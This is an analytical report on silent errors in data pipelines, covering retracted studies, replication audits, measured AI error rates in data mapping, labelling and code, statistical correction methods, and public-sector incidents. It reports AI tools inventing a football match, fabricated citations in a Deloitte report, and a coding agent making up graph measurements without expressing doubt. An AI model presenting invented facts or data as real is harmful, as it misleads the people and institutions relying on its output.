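The most recent case began with flawed input data. *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in April 2024 by researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), estimated how temperature and rainfall affect incomes. It used economic records from more than 1,600 regions over about 40 years. The figures for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s contained implausible swings, which the statistical model treated as evidence of climate effects.

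Few readers would have suspected that one country mattered, because it is a tiny share of such a dataset. When a team that included the economist Solomon Hsiang reran the analysis without Uzbekistan, the projected loss of global output by 2100 fell from about 62% to 23%. The team published the result in *Nature* in August 2025. Separate critics argued that the original paper understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together and don't count as independent evidence.

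PIK's researchers corrected the data and changed their method. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), and the researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 with a plan to resubmit. Their estimate of lost income for the middle of the century fell from 19% to 17%, according to Particle News' *Nature retracts influential climate-economy study over major data method flaws*, a much smaller change than in the critics' figure for 2100. The error therefore changed the conclusion about the size of the loss in 2100, but not the claim that warming will be very costly.

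Central banks had relied on the paper's damage estimates through the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors. The NGFS had built the estimates into its long-term climate scenarios, which banks can use to assess their risks. It put a disclaimer on its website after the critiques appeared, and in December it told users to bear the retraction in mind (NGFS, 2025). It said that its short-term scenarios, and most results about only the shift to a low-carbon economy, were unaffected, and it promised an updated method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) notes that the revised analysis found a smaller economic impact. A bank that had copied the old loss estimates into its own model would have to find and replace them itself.

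### Simple checks that would have helped

A fairly simple check could probably have caught each of the six errors earlier, in most cases one of the controls that supporters of the pipeline view recommend.

| Case | Time until someone found the error | A check that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | 5 years | Run the program on sharp data from a protein with a known structure |
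| Cancer signatures | About 1 year, but the trials ran until 2010 | Trace a few gene names and labels back to the raw data |
| COPD trial | Up to 11 months | Have a second programmer prepare the data separately |
| Chemistry scripts | 5 years | Run them on a different operating system |
| Covid cases | About a week | Count cases before and after the transfer |
| Climate damages | 16 months | Repeat the estimate without each country in turn |

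These mistakes look easier to catch in hindsight than they were, because nobody knew which of many possible checks would matter. Still, in five of the six cases the mistake arose while a person or program was converting, labelling or combining data, the kind of work that organisations are most likely to call operational.

### Errors that changed little

Excel has damaged far more papers than any of these errors, but with much less effect. It reads some gene names as dates, so SEPT2, short for septin 2, becomes 2 September. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta reported in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016) that about a fifth of genomics papers with gene lists in Excel files contained such errors. A later survey of papers from 2014 to 2020 found them in about 31%, so publicity hadn't solved the problem. In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed the affected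 genes to avoid the errors, changing SEPT2 to SEPTIN2.

Few people have shown that a garbled gene name changed a paper's finding. The gene lists are mostly supplementary files that researchers export after the analysis, and a typical list loses a handful of genes out of hundreds or thousands. The damage is more likely to come later, when someone merges the list with another and the septin genes drop out. These errors are a good example for supporters of light rules because they are very common and nearly always harmless.

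A famous spreadsheet error in economics also had less effect than its reputation suggests. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with very high public debt had slightly negative average growth, and politicians cited the paper in arguments for austerity. One formula in the spreadsheet had left out five countries. When Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues recalculated the average, they got 2.2% instead of −0.1%. The formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference, although Samsonau writes that the error "inverted an economic conclusion". The rest came mainly from Reinhart and Rogoff's choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries, which other economists could dispute but no software test would have flagged.

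### How many published papers contain coding errors

Estimating how often pipeline errors change conclusions requires checking papers that nobody had reason to suspect. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who re-examine published work, has come closest to doing this. Small teams reran and read the code for 110 papers from 12 leading economics and political science journals, then tried reasonable changes to the analyses.

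Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, report coding errors in 26 of the 110 papers, not counting trivial ones such as a missing software package. Ten papers had errors in the control variables, eight in the sample, five in the main explanatory variable and four in the outcome. Some serious errors involved large numbers of duplicated records, a treatment variable that was wrong for many or all observations, and models that differed from the ones the paper described. The original authors didn't dispute that the errors existed but sometimes disagreed about how much they mattered.

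*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), the published version of the project, reports that more than 85% of the claims were reproducible, meaning that the original data and code gave the published numbers. Reproducible results can still contain coding errors. Anyone who reran the COPD trial's code would have got 0.72 and 1.40 again, still in the wrong columns.

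When the teams changed the analysis, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. The median estimate barely moved, and only three papers lost all of their significant results. Most of these changes replaced one defensible choice with another, such as a different set of control variables, rather than correcting a mistake. The share of estimates that stayed significant in the same direction was 64% when teams changed the sample and 45% when they changed how the outcome was defined. Both choices deserve more attention than their clerical appearance suggests, because vague requests often leave them to a language model.

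Some teams also rewrote the analysis, mostly in different software. Of 23 attempts, three produced major differences in the results and ten produced slight ones. About half of another paper's main claims no longer held when a team used a newer version of the same software, R, because its developers had changed how it draws random numbers. The chemistry scripts had a similar problem.

These 110 papers were probably better than average, because their journals require authors to share data and code, and most employ an editor to check that the code works. Even in this group, the true error rate may be higher than a quarter, because only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For most of the others, the teams started from data that someone had already converted and merged, so they couldn't have seen a mistake like the one in Chang's program or England's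 spreadsheets.

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, is the newest comparable study and covers a wider range of papers. The team took a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. Only about a quarter had data available. The team could test 145 papers, including some for which it had to rebuild the dataset from the original sources. It counted a result as approximately reproduced if the numbers came within 15% of the published ones and p-values within 0.05.

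| What the team had | Papers, weighted by claims | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only | 40 | 11% | 38% |

The team got the same answer less often when it had to redo more steps. Some of that drop must come from vague descriptions in the papers, since a team that has to guess which records to exclude will often guess differently from the authors. The three groups also contain different papers. The 62% of failures in the last row therefore shows that for many papers nobody could verify the data preparation from the text alone, but it isn't an error rate.

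Rerunning the authors' own code avoids most of the guesswork. About 9% of results came out completely different in such reruns, according to a New York Times (2026) article on the study. Abel Brodeur, who leads the Institute for Replication, told the newspaper that such failures can come from mistakes in formatting data or writing programs.

A value that can't be reproduced doesn't necessarily change a paper's conclusions. Researchers who checked 35 articles from the psychology journal *Cognition* could not reproduce 5% of 1,324 values, even with the original authors' help, but they found no clear sign that this undermined the articles' conclusions.

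Samsonau cites a higher estimate, from 2015, that a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis is almost certain to contain at least one error that alters its output. That calculation relies on assumed rates of programming mistakes, and the altered output could differ only in the fourth decimal place. If the estimate is right, most such errors must be harmless, or very little in bioinformatics would hold up. Samsonau also cites a survey that found 329 papers across 17 fields affected by leakage of test data into a model's training. Leakage nearly always makes results look better than they should, so this count is more worrying than a count of assorted bugs. But the 329 papers come from reviews that looked specifically for leakage, and nobody knows how many papers to divide by to get a rate.

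### Only discovered errors can be counted

Known cases aren't enough to tell how often errors change conclusions, because they leave out the errors nobody has found. Suppose a field has ten known cases in which an error changed a conclusion. The total is about 20 if people have found half of such errors, but about 1,000 if they have found only 1%.

The known cases are also a biased sample of errors. An error that contradicts later work, as Chang's did, is more likely to be found than one that shifts an estimate from 1 to 1.25, and famous papers get more scrutiny than obscure ones. Errors therefore look rarer than they are, and more harmful on average. So neither the COPD trial nor the short list of retractions is a reliable guide to how dangerous or how common miscoding is.

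People may also look harder for an error when they dislike or don't expect the answer. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six studies in which a type of school programme had raised test scores, then analysed data from a fictional trial of a similar programme. An accompanying file explained that 99 marked a missing score. With the 99s removed, the effect was about zero. Applicants who left them in found either a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, as expected, or a loss of 0.16, depending on which version of the data they were randomly given. A second question then gave each person the opposite version.

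Among applicants who had shown that they could run a regression, only 7.8% noticed the 99s when the wrong answer looked right. Ferman and Finamor estimate that this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when the answer looked wrong, a relative increase of 18%. The evidence for this increase is fairly weak. Their preregistered comparison found an increase of 1.0 percentage points (p = 0.61), which chance could easily explain. The stronger result (p of about 0.05) also uses the second question, which they decided to include after running the experiment.

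About 92% of people who made an error that gave the expected answer failed to notice it, compared with about 91% of those whose error gave a surprising answer. The preference for expected answers therefore hardly changes the mix of errors that go unnoticed. Both groups had a file that explained the problem. They were applicants taking a test, not researchers with months to spend on a paper, so the figures shouldn't be carried over to published work. But they are a reason not to assume that a competent analyst will notice a silent error.

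Audits that check everything, or a random sample, avoid most of the selection problem. The recheck of the COVID-19 treatment trial changed no conclusion, which supports a low $s$ for copying errors in a carefully designed trial. The Institute for Replication's results suggest a higher $s$ for errors in code. Its reports describe at least three kinds of major error among 26 flawed papers. If each kind occurred in just one paper, about 12% of the flawed papers would have a major error, though even a major error doesn't always reverse a claim. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 tasks, raising $s$ from 1% to 12% would raise the expected number of wrong conclusions from 0.2 to 2.4.

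That value comes from a few papers in two academic fields. Outsiders mostly cannot see companies' data for drug submissions or laboratories' scripts for safety tests, and nobody appears to have published a random audit of either from raw data to conclusion. The COPD error became public because the researchers reported it themselves. A company has no reason to tell anyone about a reversed label it finds before submitting its data, and any it misses also go unreported.

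## How often AI makes silent errors in mapping, labelling and coding

People or ordinary software made the errors in those cases, so the cases don't help to estimate how often AI gets a routine task wrong, which is the share $e$ in the formula for expected harm. Researchers measure $e$ by giving a model a task whose correct result they already know and comparing its output with that result. The error rates they find vary so much with the task, the model and the instructions that no single value of $e$ would be useful.

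### Mapping survey data and clinical records

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the mapping step in the anaemia trial. It used data from Next Steps, a British study that has surveyed the same people from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already written scripts to turn the raw survey files into clean variables such as sex, body mass index and income, and others had reviewed the code. Nixon and colleagues gave eight AI models the same raw files, with detailed instructions for 20 tasks covering 102 variables, and compared the results cell by cell with the researchers' version. All eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and were small enough to run on a good personal computer.

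The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 85.9% of the variables right, and Ministral 3 14B got 52.6%. A categorical variable counted as right if at least 95% of its cells matched. The smallest model never produced any valid output, but that failure was obvious.

Nixon and colleagues then ran the same simple regressions on three versions of the data. The table shows the results for income at age 32, in pounds, with 95% confidence intervals.

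| Comparison | Researchers' data | Gemma 4 31B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black African | 54 (−6 to 114) | Identical | 165 (106 to 224) |
| In paid work at 19 and not | −39 (−64 to −12) | Identical | 11 (−15 to 36) |
| Male and female | 46 (25 to 67) | Identical | 38 (17 to 59) |

Ministral coded a set of missing answers as 1 instead of −1. This error made a difference that could have been chance clearly significant, and made a significant one disappear. The model's scripts ran without warnings and the variables looked normal. When the outcome was body mass index, its data gave almost the same results as the researchers' data, so a user who checked only those regressions would have trusted it.

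Gemma's data gave identical results in all six regressions, even though about one in seven of its variables didn't match. Six regressions on one survey are too few to show that such mismatches are usually harmless. Most of Gemma's mismatches were in how it coded missing answers, and excluding those cells raised its share of correct variables from 86.2% to 94.4%. Ministral's worst error was also in coding missing answers.

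Accuracy depended heavily on the instructions. When Nixon and colleagues named only the variable and its categories and left the rules to the model, only 63.1% of the variables the best model produced were correct. Some of the variables counted as wrong must reflect reasonable choices that differ from the researchers' own. A company can reduce the problem by settling such choices before the model writes any code. Hammad and Nojiri built a tool to do this, which picks out up to three risky phrases in a request and offers two readings of each.

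Small models are worth testing even though much stronger ones exist. Many agreements on sensitive data forbid researchers to send individual records to an outside cloud service, so they can't use most of the strongest models. An error rate measured on the best commercial model may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate in work on the most sensitive data.

Published error rates for current models are hard to find for the standards that drug trials use, such as SDTM and MedDRA, a medical dictionary for coding side effects. There is some work on related standards. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) describes an agent that maps medical terms to OMOP, a common format for pooling health records from many institutions. The agent looks up candidate terms in the official vocabulary, and a user guides the choice. This should prevent invented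 codes, but it can't rule out a wrong choice between two real ones, such as coding "patient feels cold" as a common cold. The paper calls the consequences of incorrect mapping high-stakes and considers expert validation necessary. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Data Standardization* (2025) studies mapping to FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, and concludes that using language models is feasible but needs improvement. A company that wants to know $e$ for its own SDTM conversion will probably have to measure it.

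### Labelling text

In the largest study of labelling, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 models relabel the texts from 37 labelling tasks in published social science research, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested each of 2,361 hypotheses once with the human labels and again with the AI labels from each model and prompt. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted an AI result as wrong if it differed from the human one in statistical significance or, when both were significant, in direction.

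For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the results were as follows:

- Where the human labels showed no significant difference, the AI labels showed one in 26.3% of cases.
- Where the human labels showed a significant difference, the AI labels missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%.

Baumann and colleagues add these three rates and divide by two to get the 31% in their abstract. This average gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that came out wrong. For the smallest models the average was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

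These rates probably overstate the danger in some ways. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as wrong, even though the evidence has barely changed, and errors were most common near the threshold. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contain a certain keyword with texts that don't, a comparison researchers may have no reason to make. But the rates may also understate the danger, because Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the models may have had easier texts to label than they would in a real project.

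The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. Better labels lowered the risk but did not eliminate it. On one task, a model scored 96% on a standard measure of labelling quality and still had a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a statistically significant result in the right direction, the estimated effect size was off by 40% on average.

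An obvious check is to have a second model label the same texts. Yang and Wang found that leading models with similar overall scores gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models disagree on a multiple-choice question, at least one is wrong, so comparing them would expose many errors. But agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right, because different models often make highly correlated errors, according to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

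### Writing analysis code

Many statistics on errors in AI-written code leave out silent errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven mostly older models. It excluded programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because classifying those errors requires knowing what the program was supposed to do. That was sensible for a study of this size, but it means the count leaves out errors like the merge that dropped 40 patients.

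Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, counted both kinds. They had five models write quantum-computing programs for problems in physics, chemistry and optimisation, ran each program and compared its answer with one from a trusted conventional method. A model that failed could try again, up to ten attempts in all. The table shows the failed attempts at one problem, calculating the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule. The last column is the product of the other two.

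| Model | Failed attempts | Share that ran but gave a wrong number | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 793 | 2.8% | about 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 670 | 53.0% | about 355 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 712 | 87.2% | about 621 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 791 | 55.5% | about 439 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43 | 90.7% | about 39 |

GPT-5.2 failed far less often than the others, but nine out of ten of its failures were silent. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed nearly every time, mostly because it mixed explanations into its code, which stopped the programs from running. Baresi and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their failures shift from crashes to wrong numbers.

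The table supports this only in part, since one of the weaker models also had a very high share of silent failures, but it does show that the share and number of silent failures can move in different directions. Switching to GPT-5.2 would greatly reduce the number of silent errors for someone using Qwen3-Coder-480B but slightly increase it for someone using DeepSeek-V3.2. On a harder problem from particle physics, GPT-5.2 produced about 480 silent errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 about three, because DeepSeek's programs rarely ran at all. A user who judges a model by how often its code crashes could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

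Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, tested 15 models on questions about scientific datasets. To see where the reasoning went wrong, they sorted the wrong answers by the first error in each. The examples in this table apply their five error types to the anaemia trial.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model misreads what the question is about | It averages all visits, though the question is about week twelve |
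| Variable | It picks the wrong data | It uses the red blood cell count instead of haemoglobin |
| Function | It chooses or applies the wrong method | It compares final values when the plan requires the change from baseline |
| Relationship | It misjudges how variables are related | It treats a chance link between age and benefit as real |
| Conclusion | It infers something that the analysis doesn't support | It reports a benefit when the difference isn't significant |

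Small models often picked the wrong variable. Stronger models made fewer scope and variable errors, but still used wrong methods and misjudged relationships. When GPT-5.4 and several others made errors, they mostly chose or applied the wrong method, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often misjudged how variables were related. Wrong methods are harder for reviewers to catch than wrong variables, because a column name is visible in the script, but recognising a wrong method requires knowing which method the question calls for.

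On open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 58%. It correctly answered 95% of the questions that only required describing the data, 53% of those about causes and 35% of those that required a prediction. These scores are a poor estimate of how often a coding agent would be wrong in practice. The models had to give their reasoning and answer in a single response, whereas an agent can run its code, look at the output and try again. The scores may also partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark's conventions. After Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on other questions from the benchmark, its score rose from 5% to as much as 55%. It probably learned which procedures and answer formats the benchmark accepts, rather than becoming nearly as good a statistician as GPT-5.4. Some of the stronger models' answers that were marked wrong may therefore be defensible.

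One example from real work with agents comes from the tritium program TMAP8. Bhave and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to implement a published model of how tritium escapes from a ceramic damaged by radiation. The agent followed the paper and left out the term for the tritium released when heat repairs the damage. Bhave and colleagues think agents tend to reproduce a published description's flaws along with its correct parts, so a reviewer who compares the code only with the paper might approve the flaws too.

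In the second case, Codex with GPT-5.4 had to read measurements off a published graph as part of its job. It captured some of the trends but ignored some data points and made up others, without expressing any doubt, and the developers had to read the graph by hand. The measurements were for testing the simulation, so invented points could have made a bad simulation look good or a good one look bad. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that agents from 2026 still make silent errors in work that nobody designed to trick them.

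### Newer models and old figures

Newer models usually make fewer errors on the same task. In the test by Nixon and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B got 73.9% of the variables right and its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B, got 81.7%. Stronger models than those in these studies have come out since, so the 31% from Baumann and colleagues is probably higher than the present risk. But the improvement may not continue at the same pace. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, moving from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to an 8-billion one cut the risk by 13.6 percentage points, and moving from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only five more.

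Changing the model also changes which errors occur. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings on two tasks in which the correct finding was "no effect". In one task, the models classified peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not. The reviews predate public chatbots, so a combination counted as giving a false result if it labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written. In 73.9% of cases where a combination gave a false result with one model, it did not give one with the next model released.

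The second task was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day should have come out lower about half the time, and a model that picked it 53% of the time or more was counted as giving a false result. Of these false results, 72.7% didn't carry over to the next model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. With the 100 pairs of days tested, a model that guessed would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs, so about 69% of false results would disappear with the next model even if every model were guessing. The peer review task doesn't have this problem, because an error-free labeler would call none of the reviews AI-written.

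If errors depend this much on the model, a good test result for one version doesn't show that the next version is safe for the same task. A company that has checked its labelling prompt carefully should check it again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

### Correcting an average with a random sample

A company can get a reliable average from a model that makes errors if someone labels a random sample of the records by hand. The differences between the human and AI labels show the AI's average error, which the company can then subtract. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) credits the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

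Suppose there are $N$ records, and $A_i$ is the AI's label for record $i$. A person labels a random sample $S$ of $n$ records, and $H_j$ is the human label for record $j$. The corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} (H_j - A_j).$$

The first part is the AI label averaged over all records. The second is the human label minus the AI label, averaged over the sample.

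For example, an AI reads 10,000 notes from patient visits and labels 2,000 of them, or 20%, as reporting dizziness. A doctor reads 400 randomly chosen notes without seeing the AI's labels and finds dizziness in 62. In these notes, the AI raised 22 false alarms and missed two cases. Each false alarm counts as −1 and each missed case as +1, so the differences add up to −20, or −0.05 per note. The corrected estimate is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, or about 15% of the notes.

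The doctor could also have ignored the AI and used the 62 cases in 400 notes, which gives 15.5%. But that estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for the corrected one. To get the same precision without the AI, the doctor would have to read about 900 notes, so the AI's labels save the doctor from reading about 500 notes even though they are biased.

The correction works because a random sample has, on average, the same mean error as the whole set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, the method is right on average at any sample size, without estimates of the AI's sensitivity or specificity.

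In a trial, someone has to check a sample from each group and correct each group separately. In the heart drug example, where false alarms among treated patients hid the benefit, this would on average lower the treated group's rate from 18% to the true 10% and the control group's from 17.75% to 15%, revealing the 5-point benefit. But this takes a lot of checking. Even with 400 notes checked in each group, the correction alone would have a standard error of almost 2 points.

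*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages for these methods, ppi_py and dsl, which also correct regressions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents another, pppower, which calculates how many human labels a study needs. The AI's labels can also be probabilities. If the model gives a note a 60% chance of reporting dizziness, keeping the 0.6 instead of rounding it to "yes" can make the corrected estimate more precise, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows for regressions.

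### When the correction fails

The sample has to be random. If the doctor checks notes from only one hospital, the correction reflects only the AI's errors there. The doctor can check difficult records more often, as long as whoever draws the sample knows each record's chance of selection and weights the record accordingly, so that a note with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten notes. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses such a design to concentrate human labels where the AI seems least reliable.

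Precision depends mainly on the number of records checked, not on their share of the total, so a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that having experts label 5–10% of the records is typically sufficient. For 10,000 notes, 5% is 500, which is plenty for many purposes. But for the 400 patients in the anaemia trial, 5% is 20, and with errors as frequent as in the dizziness example, the standard error would be more than 5 percentage points.

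The correction can also make the estimate less precise if the AI is poor. If the AI had raised 60 false alarms and missed 40 cases among the doctor's 400 notes, the corrected estimate would still be 15%, but its standard error would be about 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 from the doctor's labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* gives a version of the formula that multiplies every AI label by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and 0 ignores the AI. With the best weight, the estimate should in theory be at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. In practice the gains are often small or negligible, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026).

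Baumann and colleagues tested two such corrections on their hypotheses. With as few as 100 human labels, one of them lowered the false positive rate to the intended 5%. But the corrected analyses missed more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points, than analyses that mixed human and AI labels without a correction. On average, the best approach was to use 1,000 human labels and no AI labels, and even that left a risk of about 20%. Their datasets had at most about 10,000 texts, and their models are now old. A correction should do better with more accurate labels, and it is most useful when there are far more records than people could read.

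The method can also fail if the doctor checks notes in batches and stops as soon as the drug looks safe, because the usual confidence intervals are then no longer valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* develops intervals that remain valid in this case, but they only help if the company knows to use them.

This kind of check can't find some errors in a pipeline. A sample drawn from the merged table of the anaemia trial can't include the 40 patients whom the merge dropped, so the differences could all be zero while the estimated benefit is still too high. To find that error, someone would have to draw the sample from the hospitals' original records.

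Random samples can also miss rare but large errors. If one haemoglobin value in 1,000 is ten times too high, a random sample of 400 values has a 67% chance of including none of these errors. Yet they would raise a group's average by about 0.1 g/dL, a tenth of the drug's true benefit. A simple range check on all the values would find them much more reliably.

The correction also fixes only the average, not the individual labels. If the company later uses the same labels to ask whether older patients report more dizziness, it needs a new correction, although it can reuse the doctor's labels if they include enough older patients.

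Finally, the formula treats the human labels as correct. If the doctor misreads a note the same way the AI did, the difference for that note is zero and the error stays in the estimate.

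## Whether reviewers catch the errors

All three views of how to govern operational tasks depend on somebody finding most errors before they do harm, so the share of errors caught, $c$, is important to each view.

Since 2025, at least four public bodies have received AI-assisted office work with serious errors. Each case had some form of check, but the checks failed for different reasons.

### An invented football match

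In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which advises the city council on public events, recommended barring fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had argued for the ban. In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the force said Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief constable twice told MPs that the claim hadn't come from AI, then wrote to them in January 2026 that it had come from Microsoft Copilot.

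According to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of police forces, the force has a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but some of the report's material never went through it. The letter adds that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Senior officers approved it anyway, although looking up West Ham's fixtures would have revealed the mistake within minutes.

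Evidence in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, suggests that Copilot was used without authorisation and that the chief constable didn't know at first. A rule requiring extra checks of AI-assisted work would have done little here, because the people who had to apply it didn't know that AI was involved. The MPs also criticise the advisory group for not challenging the police, although the events were on the public record.

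The group made its original decision on 16 October, eight days before it received the report, so the invented match can't have caused that decision. But the police watchdog, the IOPC, says the report underpinned the ban. Both can be true if "the ban" means the final outcome, because the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called a wholly fresh consideration, and kept the ban. Other AI output had reached the group earlier, in a police letter of 10 October. The letter exaggerated the disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and the Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search.

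People also made serious errors. The police report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been on duty in Amsterdam, a number the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors the number was 1,200. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment. The AI errors probably strengthened a case that officers already believed, and nobody can say whether the ban would have gone ahead without them. In August 2026, the IOPC was investigating the former chief constable and four others, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

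### Recruits sent on the wrong course

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool in autumn 2025 to sort recruits' résumés. Recruits who had already worked in law enforcement needed four weeks of online training, and everyone else needed an eight-week course at the agency's academy. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* relays an NBC report, based on two unnamed officials, that the tool put anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" in the experienced group, including other kinds of officer and people who wrote that they hoped to become an ICE officer.

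A person checked the résumés only after the agency had discovered the problem and some recruits had gone to field offices. The totals could have revealed the problem earlier, because the tool labelled most new applicants as experienced. A recruiter who expected a much smaller share could have read twenty résumés and found the fault the same day.

The label determined which course a recruit took, so the error directly affected training, but the size of the harm is much less clear. The officials didn't know how many recruits had missed the academy course or how many of those had begun making arrests, and they said that field offices give extra training before anyone goes out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that recruits with police experience also faced less scrutiny in their background checks, so mislabelled recruits may have been checked less closely too. In July 2026, the agency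 lengthened its academy training and told past graduates to attend additional training.

### A thousand contracts at $34 million

In March 2025 an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day, using AI to write some of the code. The tool had older OpenAI models read roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, extract its value and judge whether the department needed it. ProPublica (2025) found that the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It labeled over 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

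The engineer says that staff later corrected the values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department describes several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. But employees told ProPublica that the process was so opaque they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier that year, before the tool existed, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. It is unknown whether reviewers of the tool's list had more time.

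ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled, but there is no evidence that a misread value caused any of the cancellations. Human reviewers may well have caught the wrong values, since the correct numbers were in public databases and the same figure appearing a thousand times is hard to miss. The judgments about need are harder to check. In one case described by ProPublica, the model's output called a contract "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but marked it munchable because it was administrative support. A hurried reviewer could find that explanation reasonable.

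Outsiders can't measure how well the review worked without knowing which contracts it stopped, and the department's lists of cancellations have been incomplete. Democratic staff of a Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had disclosed, according to ProPublica.

### False references in a welfare review

The Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients who must look for work. Deloitte's July 2025 report cited books and articles that don't exist and contained an invented quote from a court judgment. The report cost A$440,000, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

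Deloitte (2025) told the finance department in a letter that staff had used AI at the end of the project for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting citations. This is operational work by almost any definition. The firm had trained its staff to compare AI output with the sources, and according to the letter, a review corrected some errors but missed others. But six weeks later, the chief executive wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that the firm hadn't followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

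The errors came to light because a welfare academic read the report and alerted a journalist. One of the supposed authors confirmed that two of the books didn't exist. *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025), the department's correspondence, shows that the client hadn't known about this use of AI. The department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back.

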